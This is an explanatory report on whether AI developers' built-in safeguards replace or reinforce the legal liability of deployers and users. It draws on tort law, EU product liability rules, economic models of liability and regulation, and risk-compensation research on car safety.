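# Do safeguards built into AI models replace legal liability for deployers and users, or reinforce it?

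## What safeguards and liability each do, and what it means for one to replace the other

Companies that train large AI models build in safeguards. The models refuse some requests, filters screen inputs and outputs, and staff close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Legal liability is a much older protection. Courts can make a business or a person pay for harm they cause, including harm they cause with an AI model. This report is mostly about the liability of businesses that deploy a model and people who use it, or "downstream liability" for short.

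Safeguards and liability both protect against the same harms, so safeguards can weaken or strengthen liability. A business that trusts the model's filters may stop checking the output. A judge may treat the business more leniently because the model had filters, or a legislature may shield firms with good filters from lawsuits. All of these would weaken liability. But filters also leave records that help victims win in court, and once most careful firms use a certain filter, a court can expect other firms to use it too.

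### What the developer builds in

A model-level safeguard is a restriction or check that the company that trains a model (the developer) builds into or around it. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, sorts these safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the protections working over time.

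*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly complete set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to follow written principles that rule out help with large-scale harm. The developer also uses two classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and harmful. One screens each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks the request and the answer together. Both block what they find harmful and log the incident. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to come back under a new account. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the logged incidents and reports the user to the authorities.

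These tools do different jobs, which matters a good deal for liability. Refusal training, classifiers and account reviews all prevent harm. Classifiers and account reviews also create a record of who asked for what, while refusal training does not by itself alert anyone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists another type of safeguard, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Forum also notes that companies further down the chain can run classifiers and monitor users. Here, those measures count as part of the companies' own care, not as model-level safeguards.

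The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. However, it found no safeguard that is reliable in every context, and it suggests that developers may need to combine several. It also says that evidence from real-world use is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. A business that builds on someone else's model will therefore often know that a filter exists without knowing what share of harmful cases it stops.

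### Developer, deployer, user

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, set out the chain. The developer creates and trains the model. The deployer adapts it to a particular purpose and offers it as a product or service. The user operates the product and gets output from it. At the end stands the recipient, who feels the effects without having had any part in producing them, such as a bank's customer whose application an AI system turned down. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who goes on to read European law: the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call the user.)

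Developers, deployers and users each know only part of what can go wrong. The developer knows the model's weak points but not what people will do with it. The deployer chooses the setting in which harm can occur, but is often smaller and less expert than the developer. The user knows the task best, but may not know about faults that the developer or deployer has already found. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the entire burden on one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control.

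One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so there is no separate deployer to sue. Two companies can also split the roles, as when Microsoft ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such cases the two companies can agree by contract who pays for what.

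When one company develops a model and another deploys it, the deployer's choices can undo the developer's safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that fails to flag a prompt about a school shooting followed by searches for one high school's map and for local gun stores, because it runs each search independently. The paper shifts responsibility from the company that trained the model towards the one that cut the memory between turns and shipped the product without adding its own safeguards.

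### The rules a court applies

Injured people mostly sue under tort law, the part of private law that covers wrongful harm. Under its default rule, negligence, a person or company must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that in the United States everyone owes this care to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. Courts look to safety statutes and industry practice to decide what care is reasonable. Ignoring them is strong evidence of negligence, while complying with regulation is usually necessary but not enough to show reasonable care.

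In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) apply this reasoning to AI developers and count brittle or missing safeguards as evidence of carelessness.

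Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless, only that the defendant caused the harm in the relevant way. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to add to the list. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends no-fault liability to software, including AI systems, whether it is on a device or in the cloud. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

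Claimants under that directive must prove a defect, even though they need not prove fault. A product has a design defect if its design makes it less safe than the law requires. The European test, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, is "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that legislation requires. A safeguard is part of the product under this test, so a weak or missing one could be the defect. Anyone, including a deployer, who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as its manufacturer. American law was less settled when van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed it in 2024. The few courts that had considered whether software is a product mostly did not treat it as one unless it came inside a physical product.

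When several parties share the blame, the court divides it among them, which lawyers call apportionment. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. Under comparative negligence, the victim loses only their own share and can recover $99,000. If each defendant owes only its own portion, the rich one pays $1,000, but under joint and several liability the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from it. In places that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, the victim recovers nothing because of their 1% fault.

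An AI system cannot pay damages, so it gets no share of liability, though jurors may still want to give it one. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 American participants divide fault in invented accidents among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% blamed the system in at least one case. The experimenters then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, the deployer did not absorb all of the system's share, and some of the blame moved to the user or the victim. Much of that shift occurs because removing one party raises everybody else's percentage. Allowing for this leaves 26 of 95 answers, or more than a quarter, which seems the fairer count.

 

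The smaller count is safer to rely on. Either way, a juror who thinks the filter failed has to blame some person or company for the failure, and it will not always be the company that chose the filter.

### Substitutes, complements and three separate questions

Two protections are substitutes if more of one reduces the value or amount of the other, and complements if more of one increases the value or amount of the other. People often mean different things when they argue about whether safeguards and downstream liability are substitutes.

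Some people who ask whether safeguards replace liability want to know whether deployers check less, or users take less care, because the model has safeguards. A familiar worry is risk compensation, in which people behave less carefully because a protection makes the activity feel safer.

Others mean that a safeguard could serve as a defence in court. A deployer may argue that relying on the developer's filter was reasonable care. A developer may argue that a user who bypassed the safeguard broke the chain of causation, so the user, not the developer, caused the harm. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer making that second argument would have to prove who the user was, that the user bypassed the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards were sufficient in the first place. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that American courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone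 else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That is harder to argue for a developer with a filter against that misuse, since the filter suggests it was foreseeable.

Legislatures can also replace one protection with the other by statute. A safe harbour, for instance, shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that lawmakers may shield firms that comply with regulation in this way, but urge caution.

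Safeguards may affect deployers' conduct and their legal liability differently. Deployers might become careless even though courts still hold them liable, or a legislature might grant immunity to firms whose conduct hasn't changed.

### A deployer decides whether to review

Suppose a deployer runs a service in which each job has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. An employee can review the output first. Review costs 20 and catches 80% of the harmful cases that reach it. The expected saving from review is then

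1,000 × 10% × (share of harmful cases the safeguard lets through) × 80%

and a deployer that watches its costs will pay for review only if it expects to save more than 20 for itself.

| Situation | What review really saves | What the deployer expects to save itself | Does it review? | Is review worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, deployer bears the whole loss | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
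| Safeguard blocks 90% | 8 | 8 | No | No |
| Safeguard blocks 50%, deployer believes 90% | 40 | 8 | No | Yes |
| No safeguard, deployer bears a tenth of the loss | 80 | 8 | No | Yes |

With no safeguard, the expected harm is 100. Review costs 20 and reduces the expected harm to 20, so the total cost falls from 100 to 40. Liability gives the deployer a reason to review, because a deployer that never had to pay for harm would save nothing by reviewing.

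A safeguard that blocks 90% leaves an expected harm of 10 before anybody reviews anything. Review would cost 20 and prevent only 8 of that harm, so dropping it is efficient for society as well as for the deployer. In this case, the threat of a lawsuit no longer prevents any harm that the safeguard doesn't, so the two are substitutes as far as prevention goes. Review breaks even when the safeguard blocks 75%. With the 90% safeguard, review becomes worthwhile again if the harm exceeds 2,500. These figures are based on the assumption that the employee is as good at catching what slips past the filter as at catching everything else. If people and filters miss the same cases, review prevents less than 8.

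Negligence and strict liability differ here in who bears the remaining 10 in harm. Under Hand's formula, the deployer was not careless to skip review, because review would cost 20 and prevent only 8 in harm, so it owes the victims nothing. Under strict liability, it must compensate them, but it still skips review because paying compensation is cheaper. A court that excuses this deployer therefore makes no one less safe, but it leaves the injured person to bear the loss.

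A deployer may also overestimate the safeguard. If it really blocks only half the harm, the expected harm is 50, and review would have cut the total to 30. The deployer makes this mistake even though it bears the whole loss, and the mistake is easy to make given how little developers disclose. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies no filter can block every forbidden output and also pass every permitted one. Their proof sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use, so it does not show that filters work badly. They recommend writing the requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. A filter that blocks 90% of forbidden outputs in the developer's tests may well block only 50% in one particular business's use.

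In the last row, the deployer has no safeguard to trust and skips review because nine tenths of the loss falls on other people. This is moral hazard, which means taking too little care because someone else bears part of the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the general result that deployers check too little whenever they bear less than the full social cost of a failure. The problem is typically worse when strangers get hurt because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes, people who could be injured themselves have a reason to be careful that no insurance payment removes.

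In all three cases where review stops, the deployer sees the same figure, 8. An outsider who knows only that a firm dropped its review after installing a model with good filters cannot tell which case applies. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Efficient relaxation needs no remedy. Better information corrects mistaken trust but does not help when a firm knows the risk and does not bear it. More liability corrects moral hazard, but it helps with mistaken trust only to the extent that it gives the deployer a reason to test the filter for itself.

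### When the safeguard makes liability work

A deployer's share of the loss, taken as given so far, depends in practice on whether victims can win their claims, and they often cannot. To take a case from van der Merwe and colleagues, someone whose bank login was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved.

Suppose there is no safeguard and victims sue successfully 20% of the time. Review still saves 80, but the deployer expects to save only 16 itself, so it skips the review. Liability does not change its behavior. If a safeguard that logs incidents raises the success rate to 50%, the deployer expects to save 40 and does the review. The safeguard has made liability effective, so the two are complements in this case.

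Parts of the law already rely on records in this way. The EU directive lets claimants ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. Mukherjee and Chang treat an AI system's logs and risk assessments as documents that a claimant can obtain and use. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act on a person's behalf, argues that liability rules should complement certification by making responsibility traceable. It would hold the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. None of this guarantees an increase from 20% to 50%. The developer may hold the logs while the victim is suing the deployer, and a log can also show that the victim or the user ignored a warning.

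A real safeguard blocks some harm as well as keeping records, and the two have opposite effects on the deployer's incentive to review. If suits succeed half the time, the deployer expects review to save it 40 multiplied by the share of harmful cases that get through the safeguard. It reviews if the safeguard blocks less than half of them. If the safeguard blocks more than three quarters, review is not worth its cost to anyone. Between those two levels, review would still be worth doing, but the deployer skips it because victims lose too many of their cases. The same safeguard can therefore complement liability at one strength and substitute for it at another.

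The example also treats the strength of the safeguard as fixed, but the developer chooses it. Formal models let both sides choose. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the developer may spend too little on safety because the fees it collects do not cover the full benefit to everyone else.

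## What economic models predict

Long before AI models were sold, economists asked whether society should control dangerous activities by letting victims sue after an accident or imposing safety rules beforehand. Most treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Actual policy often uses both. An American drug company has to test a new medicine before selling it, and patients it harms can still sue. A few formal models explain why using both might make sense, and a more recent one treats an AI developer and a deployer as players in the same game.

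### Why neither liability nor regulation is enough alone

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, pictured many firms that each do something risky. A firm can spend an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction. Firms differ in the harm h that an accident of theirs would cause. The best x for society is the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm,

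x + p(x) × h

so firms that could do more damage should spend more.

Each firm knows its own h, which is the great advantage of liability: the party that knows the risk decides what to do about it. But the firm may never be sued, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to it, and it can't pay out more than it owns. If q is the chance of a lawsuit and y is the firm's assets, it minimizes

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

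If a firm could cause $100,000 of harm but has $60,000 in assets and expects a 50% chance of being sued, it will behave as if only $30,000 were at stake.

Regulation avoids both problems, because a firm has to meet the standard before it can operate. But the regulator can't see each firm's h, so it sets one standard for all of them, at the level that suits a firm of average risk. Firms that pose little danger then spend too much on care, and very dangerous ones spend too little.

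When firms face both regulation and liability, each takes the care that the standard demands or the care that the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. Since liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the standard, the regulator can lower the standard and stop overburdening the safer ones. In Shavell's numerical example, harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard under regulation alone is $86.12 of care per firm.

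| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. At the other extreme, if every victim sued and every firm could pay, the best standard would be zero.

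In this model, liability and regulation are imperfect substitutes, in the sense that society needs less of one when it has more of the other. The standard in the table rises as liability gets weaker. People often cite the model as an argument that the two are complements, and it does show that using both is usually best.

The result also depends on what the regulator knows that firms don't. In an extension, Shavell adds an amount of harm that is the same for every firm and that only the regulator can observe. Firms guess that it is $10,000. If they have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 when their guess is right and $81 when the true figure is $20,000. When the true figure is zero, there should be no standard. The deployer that overrated its filter in the earlier review example is like the firms that guess too low, and a standard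 can correct its mistake. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell firms what it knows because the information is too technical. That seems less true of a filter's miss rate, which a developer could publish.

Shavell thought the law roughly follows this pattern. Ordinary lawsuits handle cases like a tree falling on a neighbor's garage, where the owner knows the tree better than any official could and everyone can see whose tree did the damage. Regulation is prominent for toxic chemicals and nuclear plants, where an accident may cost more than the operator owns and victims may fall ill decades later. His companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), adds administrative costs to the comparison. These costs favor liability because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must visit careful firms too.

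Liability may affect behavior less than these formulas imply. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) tested the main rules in a laboratory experiment. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both worked better than no liability. However, participants who faced no liability took far more care than theory predicts, so introducing liability helped much less than expected. If deployers are like these participants, weakening their liability would reduce safety less than Shavell's model suggests.

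### When nobody knows what the court will demand

In Shavell's model, firms take too little care because they don't pay for all the harm they do. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different problem, which arises even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under negligence, a firm has to choose how much care to take before it knows what level the court will consider reasonable.

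In a 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues explain that extra care saves a firm money in two ways. It prevents some harm, which saves money only when the firm would have had to pay for that harm, and it lowers the chance that a court finds the firm careless.

Suppose a firm spends $10 on care, and this is the ideal amount because one more cent would prevent exactly one cent of expected harm. The remaining expected harm is $2. The firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere from $9 to $11, so it has a 50% chance of losing a case. Another cent of care saves the firm half a cent in prevented harm, because it pays for harm only half the time. That cent also cuts its chance of losing by half a percentage point, which saves another cent because its expected bill if it loses is $2. The firm saves 1.5 cents by spending 1, so it will spend more than the ideal amount.

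If the standard could be anywhere from $5 to $15, spending another cent on care still saves the firm half a cent by preventing harm, but it lowers the chance of losing in court by only a tenth of a percentage point, which saves another fifth of a cent. The total saving of 0.7 cents is less than the cent spent, so the firm will stop short of $10. Firms therefore take too much care when the standard is slightly uncertain and too little when it is very uncertain. They also take too little if extra care is very expensive at the ideal level, or if they expect courts to be much more lenient than they should be.

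A safety standard helps when firms take too little care, and it affects even firms that already exceed it. Such a firm knows that the court won't accept less care than the regulator does. This rules out the lenient outcomes it was hoping for and raises its chance of losing at any given level of care, so it takes more care. In this model the standard strengthens the incentive that liability creates, so the two are complements in the full sense. The standard should therefore be lower than the ideal level of care, since firms will exceed it on their own. For firms that already take too much care, any standard strict enough to affect them makes things worse.

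Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering, then new, as a field where the standard of care was very uncertain. Deployers of AI models are probably in a similar position today, because few court rulings exist to guide them. If so, the model predicts that they will take too little care and that clear minimum rules would help.

The original proof had a gap because it multiplied the chance of losing in court by the average harm. A court that learns a situation was especially dangerous tends to demand more care, so the cases a firm loses tend to involve worse harm than average. In a comment with the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed the gap by adding the assumptions that courts award the harm expected in advance instead of the actual harm, and that the probability of an accident doesn't depend on what the court later finds out. They call these assumptions mild, but the first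 seems like a real restriction in practice, since courts normally try to award what the victim actually lost.

In both this model and Shavell's, a low standard is best only because firms that meet it can still be held liable. If complying with the standard protected firms from lawsuits, as immunity bills propose, they would have no reason to exceed it. In the first row of Shavell's table, every firm would then spend $70, below the $86.12 that would be best with regulation alone. A legislature that grants immunity therefore needs a stricter standard than one that leaves liability in place.

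There is still a respectable case for immunity. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that because courts make mistakes, the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new, even when society would benefit. They conclude that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes replace liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. This argument is strongest where the activity is worth much more to society than to the firm doing it.

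### Unequal wealth, and victims who protect themselves

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, questions both explanations. If the regulator in Kolstad and colleagues' model knows enough to choose the right minimum, it could require the ideal level of care instead, and liability would be unnecessary. Shavell's case for using both assumes that courts don't raise damages to make up for injurers who escape liability. If victims sue only half the time, for example, a court could double the damages. When Schmitz allows for this and assumes that all injurers have the same wealth, using both regulation and liability is never better than using the right one alone.

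His own explanation is that injurers differ in wealth. Poor injurers have little to lose in a lawsuit, so only a standard makes them careful. Rich ones respond to liability, and they know their own risks better than the regulator does. If the regulator can't set different standards for the two groups, combining one standard for everybody with liability can work better than either alone, as long as enough injurers are poor. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability, because a standard unnecessarily burdens rich injurers whose activities are fairly safe.

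This argument fits AI deployers fairly well, since they range from large banks to two-person startups. But it no longer holds if the regulator can tell rich deployers from poor ones. Schmitz notes that poor injurers should then face the standard and rich ones only liability, though he adds that people might object to treating them so differently.

In the models so far, victims make no decisions. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, consider accidents that either side could prevent. In their example, preventing a fatal accident would cost the injurer 20 or the victim 40. If neither prevents it, the injurer owes the victim's family 100. The injurer should act, because its cost is lower. However, no payment can compensate the victim for dying, so the victim has an even stronger reason to act, and the injurer knows this. Each may leave prevention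 to the other. The example is loosely based on an American case from 1882, in which a railway brakesman signaled for a train to slow down and stepped between the cars to uncouple them. The crew didn't slow down, and he was killed.

Raising damages makes the injurer more likely to be the one who takes the precaution, but it doesn't rule out the bad outcomes. A safety rule does, because it requires the injurer to take the precaution whatever the victim does. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019), D'Antoni and Tabbach apply similar reasoning to victims who can reduce their exposure to a risk and whose compensation is incomplete. They find that a safety standard can allow courts to demand more care under negligence than they otherwise could. The likely reason is that injurers may ignore a very demanding court standard and pay occasional damages instead, especially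 when fear leads victims to avoid the risk. A regulatory minimum makes that strategy less attractive, since injurers have to pay for most of the precautions anyway. More regulation therefore leads to more liability in this model, whereas in Shavell's it reduces the need for liability.

### A company's filter is not a public standard

Safeguards built into AI models are a poor fit for the role of regulation in all these economic models, mainly because the regulator in them chooses the standard that minimizes society's total costs, while an AI developer chooses its own safeguards and has its own profits to consider.

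A public standard requires the injurer to take a certain level of care, whereas a filter prevents some harm itself and doesn't require the deployer to do anything more. In Shavell's notation, a filter lowers the probability of an accident at every level of care x. The advice to set a standard lower when liability also applies is therefore little help in deciding how strong a filter should be. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that firms know the exact standard and that the regulator enforces it with certainty, but a deployer often doesn't know how much a filter blocks, and the developer can change it in the next update. The older models apply more directly to laws that require safeguards or set minimum duties for deployers.

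Tsoy's model of the AI market, by contrast, has no regulator. One developer sells access to several competing deployers, and only the deployers bear the losses from accidents. The developer faces neither liability nor reputational damage. Tsoy made these assumptions because a developer doesn't fully control what deployers do with its model, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. The developer still spends money on safety because deployers will pay for a safer model. This implies that the safeguards depend partly on deployers' liability, because without it deployers would have less reason to pay for them. The effect would be weaker for a company like OpenAI, which also deploys its own models and bears some of the losses itself.

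### How a weak duty on deployers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, came to a less comfortable conclusion about duties on deployers. Their game has a regulator, a developer and a deployer, and it goes in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The developer and deployer agree on how to share the revenue.
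3. The developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The deployer adapts the model and may add more safety, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue, which depends on its final level of safety, and the companies split it.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. The deployer's minimum safety level applies to the finished product, including any safety the developer added. Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work, which rises with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

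Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the companies always share it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 2 per unit of total safety and pays the square of its own contribution.

Without regulation, the deployer adds safety until any more would cost more than it brings in. At a contribution of x, additional safety costs 2x per unit and brings in 2, so the deployer stops at 1. The developer does the same calculation and also stops at 1. Total safety is 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

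Now the regulator requires the deployer's product to have a safety level of at least 1.9, slightly below its current level of 2. The developer can do nothing and rely on the deployer to reach 1.9 alone. The developer then earns 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, up from 3. The deployer earns only 3.8 − 1.9² = 0.19, but it stays because that is better than nothing. Total safety falls from 2 to 1.9. Without the requirement, the developer would have earned 2 instead of 3 by doing nothing, because the deployer would still have added only 1.

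In this example, a floor below 1.5 changes nothing, and one between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. A floor somewhat above 2 increases safety, but the deployer provides nearly all of it. With a floor of 2.4, the developer contributes about 0.21, just enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing, and the deployer earns nothing.

A floor on the developer's contribution solves the problem. If the developer must provide at least 1.2, it provides exactly that, the deployer adds its usual 1, and total safety is 2.2. The deployer's floor of 1.9 then has no effect, because total safety already exceeds it. For both floors to have an effect, the deployer's must be higher. If it is 2.4, for example, each company contributes 1.2.

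| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| None | 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the last row, the product is safer than without regulation and both companies earn more. This can happen because each company pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work generates, so each does less than would be best for the two together. They could promise to add 1.2 each, but the deployer moves last, and once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn 3.4 by adding 1 and only 3.36 by keeping its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues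 suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get some of the revenue, there is a floor on the deployer alone that reduces safety. They also found that the range of such floors is narrower when the deployer gets a larger share. My assumption of an equal split probably makes the effect look too large, since a deployer that expected to earn 0.19 would bargain for more than half. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, revenue is 1 per unit and the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint earnings. A floor of 0.49 then reduces safety by only 2%, from 0.5 to 0.49.

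They then simulated 49,686 games in which the companies also invest in performance. The floor again backfired when it was just below the unregulated level of safety and fell mostly on the deployer. In separate examples where the floor applied only to the deployer, the developer consistently spent its money on performance and left safety to the deployer.

The result depends heavily on the order of moves. The developer can slack off because it goes first and knows the deployer will make up the difference. D'Antoni and Tabbach describe the same advantage at pedestrian crossings, where some traffic lights let pedestrians start a few seconds early so that turning drivers have to wait. In reality, a deployer can sometimes choose between developers, or pay one for better safeguards as in Tsoy's model, and either would make slacking off less profitable. In the game, the deployer also can't reduce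 the model's safety, although real deployers sometimes do.

The game also models regulation and includes no victims or courts. A negligence standard resembles a minimum safety requirement if deployers can be relied on to meet it. If many of them would rather risk a lawsuit, the developer can't count on them to provide the safety it leaves out. Strict liability sets no minimum, since it gives the deployer a reason to add safety at every level. The game therefore gives reason to worry about weak minimum duties that fall on deployers alone, and much less direct reason to worry about downstream liability in general.

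### Do safer models make deployers do less?

The same game can be used to study the opposite question of how the deployer responds to a safer model. If there are no floors and the developer raises its contribution from 1 to 2.5 for some other reason, the deployer still adds 1. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, shared equally, so the deployer earns 2 from another unit however safe the model already is. Total safety therefore rises by the developer's full increase, from 2 to 3.5.

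That follows entirely from the assumption that revenue grows in a straight line. The first precautions usually matter most. Once a product is fairly safe, customers may not pay much for further improvement, and there are fewer accidents left to be sued over. So suppose instead that the deployer's gain from a total safety level of b is

4b − b²/2

and that its costs are the same as before. Another unit of safety is now worth 4 − b to the deployer, which gets smaller as the product gets safer. The deployer stops when this equals the cost of the next small step, 2x. If the developer contributes 1, the deployer adds 1. If the developer contributes 2.5, the deployer adds only 0.5. Total safety rises from 2 to 3 instead of 3.5, so the deployer's reaction cancels a third of the improvement.

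The fraction depends on the deployer's costs. In this example they rise steeply, so the deployer drops only the last, most expensive part of its work. If every unit of safety cost the deployer a flat 2, it would add just enough to bring the total to 2. A developer that went from 1 to 2 would then leave total safety unchanged, because the deployer would go from 1 to 0. However, the developer may also supply tools that lower the deployer's costs. If monitoring tools halve the deployer's cost coefficient in the original example, the deployer adds 0.75 to the improved model's safety instead of 0.5.

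In this game, a deployer that overestimates the model's safety can cancel more than the whole improvement, which a deployer that judges it correctly never does. Suppose the deployer believes the developer's contribution has risen from 1 to 2.5 when it has really risen to 1.2. The deployer cuts its own contribution to 0.5, so total safety falls from 2 to 1.7, and the product is more dangerous even though the model is better. This is the same mistaken trust as in the earlier example of a deployer that stops reviewing output, except that here the deployer cuts back gradually.

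More liability could restore the deployer's effort. For the deployer to add 1 again alongside the improved model, the law would have to raise its gain from each unit of safety by 1.5. As in the review example, raising liability is worthwhile only if other people bear part of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives another reason why deployers may do too little when there are many of them. Each deployer's checking also helps the others by producing legal precedents, better tools and shared knowledge about safety, but no deployer is paid for those benefits.

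## Seat belts, safety caps and the evidence that protection makes people careless

In the models above, how much less careful a deployer becomes when the AI model gets safer depends on assumptions about the deployer's costs and gains. People have faced similar choices for decades with cars, medicine bottles and roofs, and researchers have measured what they do. Most of this research is about cars, and it goes back largely to an economist who concluded in 1975 that car safety rules had not reduced road deaths.

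### Peltzman's claim

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required cars to have a set of safety features. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Sam Peltzman thought these studies ignored how drivers would respond to the devices. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, quotes his conclusion that the offset from drivers' responses and other factors was "virtually complete".

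Peltzman used published death rates and economic and other variables to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He compared this estimate with actual deaths and found no benefit. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents. His cross-sectional data, which compare cases at a single time, did not show this shift.

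His explanation was that drivers want what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on, and pay for it by accepting a higher risk of an accident. A safer car makes intensity cheaper, so drivers buy more of it. LibreTexts turns this into a small model in which S measures how safe the car is:

intensity = S × risk

The driver picks the risk that maximizes (1 − risk) × intensity, which equals S × risk × (1 − risk). Since S only multiplies the expression, the best choice is a risk of 50% however safe the car is. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) If S doubles, the driver doubles the intensity and faces the same risk as before.

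Complete offset follows from that particular formula, though. Suppose a driver values each extra bit of speed less than the last, so that the payoff from driving at intensity x is x − x²/2 minus half the accident risk. In an ordinary car, this driver chooses the same intensity as the textbook's driver, but the two react differently to a safer car.

| Car and driver | Intensity | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
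| Ordinary car, either driver | 0.5 | 50% |
| Car twice as safe, driver does not react | 0.5 | 25% |
| Car twice as safe, textbook's driver | 1 | 50% |
| Car twice as safe, driver who cares less about extra speed | 0.75 | 37.5% |

The last driver gives up half of the safety gain. Under other assumptions, a driver can end up at greater risk than before. Theory gives good reason to expect some reaction, but the size of that reaction has to be measured.

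Critics soon attacked Peltzman's data. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes a reply from Peltzman, Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable for prediction. This is a serious problem because Peltzman's result depends on predicting how many people would have died without the rules. Joksch also thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped measures he considered distorting. The revised model supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths.

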